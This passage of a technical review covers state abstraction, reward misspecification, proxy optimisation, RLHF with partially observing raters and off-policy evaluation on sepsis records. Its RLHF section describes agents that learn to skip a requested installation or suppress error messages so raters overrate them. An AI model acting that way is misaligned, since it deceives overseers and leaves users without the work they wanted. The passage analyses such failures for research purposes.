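The optimal policy on the ground states takes the shortcut unless an object is in the way, and averages a reward of 0.95 per trip. If φ leaves out the object, averaging over the merged states gives the shortcut a reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5. That is more than the 0 for not taking it, so the optimal policy on the reduced states always takes the shortcut and breaks an object about once every 20 trips.

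If objects are present on a share p of trips, the shortcut's average reward is 1 − 10p. When p is above 10 per cent, this is negative, and the reduced policy never takes the shortcut. The designer meant the penalty to discourage the shortcut only when objects are present, but after the merge it lowers the expected reward of every shortcut trip equally. Raising the penalty therefore can't make the robot avoid the shortcut only on those trips. If objects are present on 5 per cent of trips, the robot always takes the shortcut when the penalty is below 20 and never when it is above 20.

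This calculation assumes that the reward includes the breakage even though the policy cannot see the object, as when a simulator records the damage during training. A designer can also make the opposite mistake and give the policy a camera but leave the penalty out of the reward. The table shows what each robot truly earns per trip if it is trained at the rate in the column heading:

| | Object on 5% of trips | Object on 20% of trips |
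|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward, object in the state | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Penalty in the reward, object not in the state | 0.50 | 0 |
| Penalty not in the reward, object in the state | 0.50 | −1 |
| Neither | 0.50 | −1 |

When the rate is 5 per cent, the last three robots behave identically, so an auditor who tests them there cannot determine whether to fix the state, the reward or both. Moving the second robot to another building is also unsafe. If it learns where the rate is 5 per cent and then works where it is 20 per cent, it keeps taking the shortcut and earns −1 per trip.

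### Safe for one reward, unsafe for the next

Q*-, a*- and π*-irrelevance depend on the reward function because they are defined by optimal values or optimal actions. Without the penalty, the shortcut earns 1 whether or not an object is in the way, and the object has no effect on later trips, so all five criteria allow the designer to leave the object out of the state. With the penalty, the shortcut's Q-values in the two states differ by 10, and the best actions differ too. Merging the two states then fails even π*-irrelevance, though it would still pass a check that used the old reward.

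Only one of the two conditions for model-irrelevance involves rewards. If merged states have equal chances of leading to each abstract state, the merge stays safe for any new reward that depends only on the abstract state and the action. The breakage penalty depends on the object, so it is not such a reward.

Rakelly and colleagues call a representation sufficient for a set of reward functions only if it meets their criterion for every reward in the set. In one of their examples, a car gains reward for switching on its headlights in the rain and loses reward for doing so in sunshine. An encoder that works well when the reward depends only on steering can still merge rainy and sunny states, which must be kept separate under the headlight reward.

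Covering more rewards makes the abstraction larger. If each of ten possible penalties depends on a different yes-or-no variable, keeping all ten variables multiplies the number of abstract states by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm can drop a variable that matters only to a penalty that does not appear in its source problems. Encoders with maximal forward information are safe for every reward that depends only on the state, and Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no other general-purpose representation is safe for all these rewards with less information.

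### Rewards that omit something people value

The robot can do only limited damage because it has only two routes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied systems that can keep changing the world in pursuit of an incomplete reward. They describe the world by L attributes, each of which raises a person's utility. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. The designer gives the system a proxy, a reward that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest. The system then raises the proxy step by step towards its highest possible level.

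Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

This is not always harmful, and the second theorem gives the condition under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each utility level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable.

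The condition matters because without it, omitting an attribute can be harmless. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, which can add up to at most 10. A system that keeps raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount keeps utility at 10, so omitting the second attribute does no harm. Diminishing returns rule out such even trades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. Their condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and its resource use never becomes negligible.

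Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, and the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the proxy is their sum, the system starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, and no attribute can fall below zero:

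| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, so an early trial would support the proxy. Utility then falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps improving. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises, which here would mean stopping when the proxy reaches 10.

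Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies, assuming that utility is concave and the constraint is convex. The first is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to implement because the system must avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. It can also prevent any improvement. In the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resource, so revenue and engagement cannot rise and utility stays at 16.

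The second remedy is for a person to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this guarantees nothing, because the system could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next update, so the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. But if the system wastes no resources, the person can put the J attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, and small steps then raise utility. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so the original proxy is correct until all four attributes reach 5. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the person to notice and respond.

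Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. At each update, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others constant. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and raises utility to 18. Trading engagement against well-being then raises utility to 20. But the person needs to observe all the attributes and know how much each one matters. Someone who sees only revenue and engagement could not tell when to change the proxy.

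### Inferring goals from someone with a simpler picture

A designer can infer a reward from people's behaviour instead of writing one, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is close to optimal in the real environment. It can infer the wrong reward when the person has merged states that the learner distinguishes.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she treats all buildings as locked and goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows about the unlocked building concludes that she prefers fast food.

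Their alternative is to infer the reward R together with the simplified transition probabilities T̃ that the person plans with. Suppose half of all people prefer the bakery and, independently, half notice unlocked buildings. Of those who walk to the restaurant in Alice's situation, one third prefer the bakery but don't see how to reach it. The standard method puts that share at zero. If Alice later visits a street where both places are easy to reach and chooses the bakery, the joint method can explain both trips by inferring that she prefers the bakery and doesn't notice unlocked buildings.

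Rane and colleagues give an upper bound on the difference in value between policies learned with and without modelling the simplification:

γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where |R|max is the largest reward in absolute size and the last factor is the largest total difference between the real and imagined next-state probabilities. Mistaking an open door for a wall makes that factor 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. The bound shows which quantities increase the risk, but it is too loose to measure the risk in a case like Alice's.

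Simulations by Rane and colleagues give more direct evidence. They used three small mazes with a pink and a yellow goal, and blocks that some simulated people knew how to cut through. In the hard case, the person preferred pink but could reach it without cutting through a block in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

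The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the same behaviour. In the hard case, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one, but each correlation covers only four cases. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the gaps in the blocks, so the study is better evidence that people can allow for someone else's simpler picture when prompted than that they do so unprompted. The joint method had similar help, because the researchers specified which detail a person might overlook. Outside a maze, there are too many such details to list by hand.

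### Raters who see only part of what happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, infers a reward from people's choices between recorded behaviours. The standard model assumes that a rater comparing behaviours with total rewards G₁ and G₂ prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. Given enough comparisons, the choices reveal every difference in total reward, and therefore the optimal policy.

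In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when the rater sees only part of the state while the policy sees all of it. The rater scores each behaviour by the total reward they expect given what they saw, so behaviours that look the same to the rater must get the same score. A program that uses the standard formula then learns how good each behaviour looks to the rater.

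In one of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a Python library. Success is worth 5, failure costs 1, and each has a probability of 0.5. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. A verbose setting records success too, but the extra text costs the user 1. A rater who sees no message about NumPy believes with some probability, called trust here, that the agent installed it. The values, not counting Python, are:

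| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value, trust 90% | Apparent value, trust 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting rater, the agent learns to skip the installation, and the rater overestimates the result by 4.5. With a suspicious rater, it learns to produce the verbose log that the user doesn't want. The agent switches between the two at 30 per cent trust. No level of trust leads it to the best choice, the default installation, because a successful one looks exactly like skipping and a failed one looks worse.

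Lang and colleagues proved a general version for cases where the state fully determines what raters observe. Suppose standard RLHF produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the optimal policy does not look best to the rater. Then the learned policy has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", raters overestimate the learned policy more than they would the optimal one, and it looks better to them than the optimal one does. In "overjustification", the learned policy gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less. Skipping NumPy has both faults, and the verbose log has only overjustification.

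A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes recover the correct reward. It can compare failed NumPy installations with and without Python to find the value of Python alone, and then work out that skipping NumPy adds nothing. The trusting rater's score of 4.5 for a silent log must then equal 0.9 times the value of a successful installation, which gives the correct value of 5. In simulations with a synthetic rater, this correction led the agent to choose the default installation at both levels of trust.

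It does not always work. In a second example, the agent can suppress error messages while installing a different package. A successful installation gives the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes. A learner could assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors and still match every choice the rater makes. The agent kept hiding errors in one of the two simulations of this example and found the optimal policy in the other. Lang and colleagues attribute the second result to luck.

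Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs generally leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, because adding rewards whose expected total is zero for everything the rater might see does not change the rater's choices. If the only such rewards are zero everywhere, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred total rewards.

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes beliefs by a few features. Lang and Forré cite a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner is given the raters' beliefs, it can attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

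Feedback provably determines the true total reward if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw. Suppose the two features are "hand near ball" and "ball grasped". If raters only ever believe that both are present or both absent, their scores don't determine the value of each feature separately, so the value of hovering near the ball remains unknown. One video that raters correctly read as "near but not grasped" would be enough to determine it.

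The raters' own features are also unknown. Lang and Forré propose using a larger set of features from inside a pretrained AI model, as long as some linear formula converts them into the raters' features. A larger set is more likely to include what raters care about, but determining the value of each feature then takes more varied examples. They have not yet tested the proposal in experiments.

### Asking people which features matter

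Demonstrations can leave out a feature for a simpler reason: the person was thinking about something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry coffee past a laptop. They assume that a person demonstrates a path τ with probability proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)), summing over every feature i.

Here φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i (such as distance from the laptop) along the path, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot cannot distinguish someone who doesn't care about the laptop from someone who forgot about it.

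In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks the person to demonstrate again with attention to them. In simulations with one neglected feature, this recovered the reward better than asking about random features. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first showing the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The differences are statistically significant but small. The researchers always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the robot can find it.

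Before looking for neglected features, the method can have a language model discard features that seem irrelevant to the task. This is another abstraction with the same risk, because the robot will never ask about a feature discarded by mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on the detection step by using the gaps it finds to correct the reward estimate and to direct people's attention when the robot asks about their preferences.

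*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people correct the robot's features in ordinary language. After a complaint about coffee near a laptop, a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, extend it to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining feature matters.

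In seven navigation scenarios, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99. Removing features could in principle recreate the problem of the forgotten penalty, but over sequences of five corrections the method performed well on both the earlier and later stages.

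These tests used conventional preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's common sense is less reliable for personal or unusual preferences. The method also ignores how strongly a person feels, so "stay even further away" does not directly increase the weight on distance. Because it computes each feature from the robot's record of the scene, it cannot add an object that the camera or encoder left out.

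## Estimating a policy's value on a reduced state

A hospital or company often has only records of decisions that other people or programs made, so it must use off-policy evaluation to assess a learned policy before adopting it. If the analyst merges states first, the estimates can match the records perfectly and still rank the candidate policies in the wrong order.

### Why an abstract model always fits its own data

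Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract Reward Processes*, proved that any state abstraction, however crude, preserves the expected return of a single policy π. Their construction fixes π, so there are no actions left to choose. For abstract states x and x′, it sets

P(x, x′) = (expected moves from x to x′ per episode) / (expected visits to x per episode),

R(x) = (expected reward earned in x per episode) / (expected visits to x per episode).

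The resulting "abstract reward process" has exactly the same expected return as π has in the ground problem.

To see why, let n(x) be the expected number of visits that π makes to x in one episode. Every visit to x′ either starts an episode or follows a visit to some x, so

n(x′) = Pr(start in x′) + Σ n(x) P(x, x′), summing over every x.

The visit counts of the reward process satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution if every episode ends. The process therefore visits each abstract state as often as π does. It earns R(x) on each visit to x, or n(x) × R(x) across all visits, which is also the reward that π earns in x. The process and π therefore earn the same total reward.

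Merged states don't have to be alike for this argument to work. Suppose half of all episodes last one step and earn 10, the other half last three steps and earn nothing, and φ merges every state into one. The average episode has 2 steps and the average step earns 10/4 = 2.5, so the reduced process has an expected return of 2 × 2.5 = 5, which is correct. But the process ends with probability 0.5 after each step, so a quarter of its episodes last exactly two steps, although no real episode does. The theorem assumes no discounting. With a discount factor, the same argument works if a visit at step t counts as γᵗ visits.

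Each policy has its own reward process. In Jong and Stone's four-state example, the processes for the four policies return 3, 3, 2 and 1, which are the true values. The abstract model with equal weights gave 2, 1.5, 3 and 2.5 because it used one set of weights for all four policies. Building the four correct processes directly would require data from each policy, and those data would be enough to compare the policies without a model.

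If every episode in a hospital's records is complete, an abstract model built by counting from those records reproduces the clinicians' recorded survival rate exactly, whatever φ merges. This is because the argument above applies to counts in the records as well as to expected counts. New records from the same clinicians would also agree with the model, apart from sampling error, so neither match is evidence that the abstraction is sound.

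In the example of the severe and mild patients, the model that ignores severity gives the exact survival rate under the clinicians' policy, 0.5 × 63.5 + 0.5 × 85 = 74.25 per cent. But it estimates survival at 85 per cent if no one is treated, when the true figure is 65, and at 63.5 per cent if everyone is treated, when the true figure is 77.5.

### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling weights each record to correct for the difference between the logging policy μ and the target policy π. If μ chose action a in state s, the weight is π(a | s)/μ(a | s), and the estimate of π's value is the average of weight times reward. An action that π takes twice as often as μ gets a weight of 2, and one that π never takes gets a weight of 0. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) introduces the method in this one-decision form, which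 is enough for the patient example.

The clinicians left 10 per cent of severe patients and 90 per cent of mild patients untreated, or 50 per cent overall. The estimates for treating no one are therefore:

| | Severe, untreated | Mild, untreated | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded survivors | 40 | 810 | |
| Weight from the full state | 1/0.1 = 10 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | (400 + 900) / 2,000 = 65% |
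| Weight from the merged state | 1/0.5 = 2 | 1/0.5 = 2 | (80 + 1,620) / 2,000 = 85% |

Weights from the full state recover the true figure. They also give the correct 77.5 per cent for treating everyone, while weights from the merged state give 63.5 per cent. A controller can follow the policy of treating no one without knowing severity, but the analyst needs to know severity to evaluate that policy because the clinicians used it to decide whom to treat.

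The analyst needs only the probability μ(a | s) for each recorded decision. If every record of an untreated severe patient contained the number 0.1, the calculation would work even if severity were not recorded. Software that makes random choices can log these probabilities. Clinicians don't, so an analyst has to estimate them from the recorded state, and the error returns if that state omits something the clinicians saw.

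Merging can also hide a lack of data. Suppose the clinicians treat every severe patient and 10 per cent of the mild ones. The records then contain no evidence about untreated severe patients, and the full-state weight would require dividing by zero. The merged state contains 900 untreated patients, all of them mild, so the estimate of 90 per cent is well supported but wrong. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for evaluation on merged states, one can measure how well the data cover a policy within the abstract model. Such a measure would not reveal the missing data here, because it compares only visits to abstract states.

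With several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this product equals the probability of the whole sequence under π divided by its probability under μ, so the estimate is correct on average. But the estimate can be very noisy. If the logging policy picks the target policy's action half the time, about one record in 8,192 matches the target policy for 13 steps in a row.

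### What merged states must share for a valid estimate

Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*, studied four types of estimator that work on merged records. The formula for each type implies a condition under which merging does no harm, provided that the target policy acts the same way in merged states:

| Estimator | Quantity it relies on | Merged states may differ in anything except |
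|---|---|---|
| Q-function method | Q-values under the target policy | those Q-values |
| Sequential importance sampling | π(a \| s)/μ(a \| s), multiplied over the steps | that ratio |
| Marginalised importance sampling | how often π reaches s and takes a, relative to the records | that relative frequency |
| Double reinforcement learning | the Q-values and the relative frequency | one of the two |

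Marginalised importance sampling avoids the long product by using a single ratio for each state and action. Double reinforcement learning combines this ratio with Q-values so that the estimate is correct if either is correct.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The hospital's original records meet none of them, because survival rates and treatment rates differ with severity. If the hospital had assigned treatment by coin toss, the ratio would be 2 for every untreated patient, whether the illness was severe or mild. Sequential importance sampling would then give the correct 65 per cent on merged states, even though the two groups have different Q-values.

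Hao and colleagues' main theorem covers all four methods. It assumes that the target policy acts the same way in merged states, that the merged records are Markov, that rewards are bounded, and that there is adequate data, among other conditions. They warn that estimates can be heavily biased if the Markov property fails.

The patient example shows that the Markov property is not quite enough. Each patient involves one decision that has no connection with the others, so the merged records are trivially Markov, yet the estimate for treating no one is off by 20 percentage points. The two kinds of abstraction that Hao and colleagues actually construct do exclude this error. One is model-irrelevance, under which severe and mild patients could not be merged because their survival rates differ. The other is a backward version, which allows φ to merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and abstract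 state x,

μ(a | s₁) = μ(a | s₂),

Pr(previous action was a, previous abstract state was x | s₁) = Pr(previous action was a, previous abstract state was x | s₂).

The first equation gives every action the same weights w(s). The second keeps those weights the same regardless of the previous action and abstract state. Neither equation involves rewards or later states, whereas all five criteria for learning an optimal policy depend on them.

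A merge that is valid for evaluation can therefore be useless for finding the ground optimum. Suppose the commuter tosses a coin each morning to choose between cycling and the bus, without looking outside. Dry and wet mornings then satisfy both backward equations, and the merged records give the correct values of 80 for cycling every day and 60 for always taking the bus. But the merge fails even π*-irrelevance, and it rules out the best policy, which is worth 92.

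Conversely, the hospital's merge satisfies π*-irrelevance but ruins the estimates. Q*-irrelevance doesn't guarantee valid estimates either. It allows φ to merge two states when, at the next step, one leads to a guaranteed reward of 10 and the other to a choice between 10 and 0. A policy that makes this choice at random earns 10 from the first state and an average of 5 from the second, so its estimated value depends on how often each state occurs in the records.

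Unlike the criteria for learning, the conditions for evaluation can depend on the logging policy and the target policy. An abstraction that gives valid estimates from one hospital's records may give invalid estimates from those of another hospital where doctors make decisions differently.

### A sepsis simulator with hidden glucose

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, tested what happens when a learner cannot see variables that the logging policy used. Their simulated sepsis patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, a policy can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range, which gives a reward of −1. A patient goes home once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped,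 which gives a reward of +1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose more likely to fluctuate.

The logging policy followed the simulator's optimal policy but took a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, then removed glucose and diabetes from the records. They built an abstract model by counting transitions and found its optimal policy. In this model, any action that never occurred in a state led to death, and the resulting policy never chose such an action.

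Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Both this method and the abstract model gave the learned policy a higher estimated value than the logging policy. But when Oberst and Sontag ran the learned policy on 1,000 new simulated patients, it did worse than the logging policy. The error occurred even though the learned policy avoided untried actions and two different estimators agreed.

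The mechanism is probably the same as in the hospital example. The logging policy could see glucose, so it would mostly have stopped treatment when glucose was normal and the patient was ready to go home. In the reduced records, stopping treatment when the other three vital signs are normal therefore appears to lead to discharge. But the hidden variables may not explain all the optimism, because Oberst and Sontag computed the importance-sampling estimate from the same 1,000 patients they had used to learn the policy.

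They then used the model to replay each patient's record under the learned policy, keeping the random influences consistent with what had happened. For about 10 per cent of the patients, the record ended in death but the replay most often ended in discharge. In one of these cases, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The average estimates had hidden this mistake, but a doctor could spot it by reading the patient's full chart.

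The replays rely on an assumption that can't be tested with data, because two mechanisms can have identical transition probabilities but imply different things about what would have happened to a particular patient. Oberst and Sontag chose a mechanism in which the outcome changes only if the new action raises the probability of some other outcome relative to that of the one that occurred. This makes the replays useful for choosing which charts to read, but their average return was about as optimistic as the model's own estimate.

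### Estimates that imply no deaths

Gottesman and colleagues, whose policies changed when they restarted k-means, also tried to estimate a sepsis policy's value from real records, this time keeping the same 750 clusters throughout. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80 per cent of them and evaluating it on the rest.

Survival earned +100 and death −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. The average stay was 13 steps, so a mortality rate of m corresponds to a value of roughly

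0.95¹³ × (100(1 − m) − 100m).

At the actual mortality rate of 21 per cent, this gives 30 for the physicians, and with no deaths it gives 51. The model-based estimates for the learned policy were between about 50 and 70, so even the lower end implied that every patient would survive. Gottesman and colleagues point out that reaching 70 would also require shorter stays.

Checking the model against past deaths would not have exposed this error. By Chaudhari and colleagues' theorem, a model built from counts of every transition reproduces the 21 per cent mortality rate under the physicians' own choices, whatever the clusters contain. The experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from clustering, because choosing the dose with the highest estimate in each cluster also inflates the result.

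Other estimators gave different answers on the same data:

| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Abstract model | learned policy worth about 50 to 70 |
| Unweighted importance sampling | values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100 |
| Weighted doubly robust, which adds a model to the weights | learned policy appears better than the physicians |
| Weighted importance sampling without a model | learned policy has no clear lead, and never treating anyone looks best |

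The last result resembles the 85 per cent estimate in the patient example. Evaluating a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors uses only the records of patients who received neither, and these patients were less ill to begin with. Giving severely ill patients more weight can correct for this only if the records include some who went untreated and the clusters separate them from less ill patients.

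The estimates also relied on very few patients. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended. These patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, so they were hardly typical. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action in each cluster matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the weights. They also recommend evaluating policies that stay close to current practice or give some probability to several treatments, because more records then contribute to the estimate.

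Some studies avoided weights by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two matched, but this doesn't show that the policy is good, because Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for a policy that never treats and for one that picks doses at random. The curves are similar because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and because most recommended dose levels are so small compared with the highest doses that the plot barely distinguishes them from no treatment.

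*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation runs on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation metric and how the researchers defined the decision problem. Random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones.

### Weights from the full state, a model on the merged one

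Chaudhari and colleagues use their theorem to build an estimator for policies that did not generate the data. Each visit at step t gets a weight ρ, the product of the ratios π(a | s)/μ(a | s) up to that step. The ratios come from the ground states, and only then does φ merge the data. The estimated reward process is

P(x, x′) = (sum of ρ over moves from x to x′) / (sum of ρ over visits to x),

R(x) = (sum of ρ × reward over visits to x) / (sum of ρ over visits to x).

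With enough data, the expected return of this process converges to the true value of π for any φ. In the patient example, it gives the correct 65 per cent for treating no one, even with a single abstract state. Hao and colleagues need stricter conditions on φ because their estimators use only merged records. Chaudhari and colleagues' method needs the logging policy's probabilities in the full state, and these may be unknown.

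Long products of ratios still make the estimate noisy, so the method can keep only the latest c ratios. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this causes no lasting bias if the last c abstract states predict what comes next as well as the full history of abstract states does. That history needs to include past actions too. In Singh and colleagues' two-state example, the abstract state never changes, so it is perfectly predictable. Yet if the actions in the data were chosen by coin toss and the target policy always chooses A, keeping only the latest ratio gives an estimated reward of 0 per step, because A follows A and B equally often in the data. The true reward is −1 per step from the second step onwards, and keeping two ratios recovers it.

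At one extreme, with a single abstract state and no dropped ratios, the method is a standard form of weighted importance sampling. At the other, with no merging and one ratio, it is an ordinary model of the ground problem. Chaudhari and colleagues tested settings in between on a pole-balancing task, the ICU-Sepsis benchmark and a small version of the video game Asterix, using k-means to group the states:

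| Problem | Ground states | Abstract states in the best version | Maximum steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | continuous | 32 | 50 |
| ICU-Sepsis | 747 | 16 | 120 |
| Asterix | 400 | 8 | 75 |

The best version had a lower error than every existing method in all 12 combinations of problem and dataset size, and the median version did in 7. On ICU-Sepsis, the best version's error was about a tenth of the best existing method's. But the researchers identified the best version by comparing each version's estimates with the true value, which a hospital wouldn't have. The best settings also changed with the amount of data, and the paper gives no principled way to choose them. The median is therefore a better guide to what a user could expect.

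Hao and colleagues' method alternates between forward and backward merging. They proved that further merging reduces the variance of the estimates, as long as the merged data stay Markov. In their tests, the logging policy was the target policy with 10, 30 or 50 per cent random exploration. Two of the four problems were video games, and the other two were control tasks with almost 300 irrelevant variables added. Their method usually had the lowest error, but Chaudhari and colleagues' method was the best in one game and the worst in the other three problems. The Q-value estimator used in Hao and colleagues' method had higher errors without merging than after it.

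Merging can also help when the analyst sees only part of the state. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) groups histories by the belief they lead to. Two beliefs can share a group only if their probabilities differ by at most ε in total. For example, if one history implies a 50 per cent chance of severe illness and another implies 52 per cent, the beliefs differ by 0.04, because the probabilities of severe and mild illness each differ by 0.02. ε limits the error, and the number of groups need not grow with the number of possible histories. The data cover the grouped problem at least as well as the original one.

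In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a neural network called InCOPE on many synthetic decision problems whose true policy values they could calculate. Given new records and a target policy, the network estimates the policy's value without further training. On ICU-Sepsis, with records of 24 to 160 patients, its average error was 0.065. The best of six other estimators, weighted importance sampling, had an error of 0.199, and a model built by counting transitions had an error of 0.211. The optimal policy in the original benchmark raises survival by 0.10 over the doctors' policy, so even an error of 0.065 could hide much of a real improvement.

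Much of InCOPE's accuracy comes from its synthetic training problems rather than patient records. Yu and colleagues trained a version that received no patient records, and its error on ICU-Sepsis was 0.093, compared with 0.072 for the full version on the same tests. An estimator like this may do badly on a hospital that differs from the training problems. Randomising the rewards in those problems made InCOPE less accurate, which suggests that their similarity to the hospital matters.

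InCOPE and Chaudhari and colleagues' method were both tested on ICU-Sepsis, using the benchmark's clusters as the ground states. The logging policy in these tests depends only on the cluster, and the true values come from the clustered model. The tests therefore don't measure the error that arises when real doctors respond to differences between patients in the same cluster.

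## Checking a representation before trusting the policy

An overseer who has to approve a policy usually did not design its states and may not know what they leave out. The designers typically report how much reward the policy earned in training, how well their model fits past data, and how much they expect the policy to improve on current practice. All three figures can look good even when the policy is wrong, so the overseer also needs to check the representation. The easiest check requires only a list of variables, and the most demanding one requires a simulator.

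### Figures that can look good when the policy is wrong

A high training return shows only that the policy works in the situations that arose during training. The maze agents that relied on their location instead of the coloured signal did well until ice pushed them onto the other path. A low return may come from observations that violate the Markov property, rare rewards, or a network that fits poorly, and the usual measures don't distinguish between these causes (Mysore, 2026, *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*).

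A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a representation is sound, because a model built from counts reproduces the return of the policy that generated the data no matter which states it merges.

Estimated improvements can be wrong even when they are statistically significant. In Liu and colleagues' sepsis model, the learned policy had a significantly higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. But in the same model, the clinicians' policy did not differ significantly in estimated value from one that never gives vasopressors and always gives the least fluid. Liu and colleagues warn that clinicians who have information missing from the model's state may achieve better outcomes than a learned policy with a higher estimated value.

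Riachi and colleagues describe a similar problem with a policy for ordering laboratory tests. According to the estimates, ordering each test at random 1 per cent of the time would provide more information than the clinicians' choices, even though the clinicians ordered more tests. A poor model of the clinicians' behaviour may have caused the error. An overseer can check for such errors with little effort by asking for the estimated value of obviously bad policies, such as never treating anyone or choosing at random. If one of them scores well, the learned policy's score is weak evidence of its quality.

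Adjusting for severity is not enough to validate a policy. In a study of the blood thinner heparin, patients did best when their actual dose was close to the dose the policy recommended, and a regression that included severity scores gave the same result. Riachi and colleagues object that the regression cannot rule out confounding. The regression also doesn't show whether the policy is right when its dose is far from the clinicians' dose, which is when the recommendation matters most.

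### Listing the dropped variables

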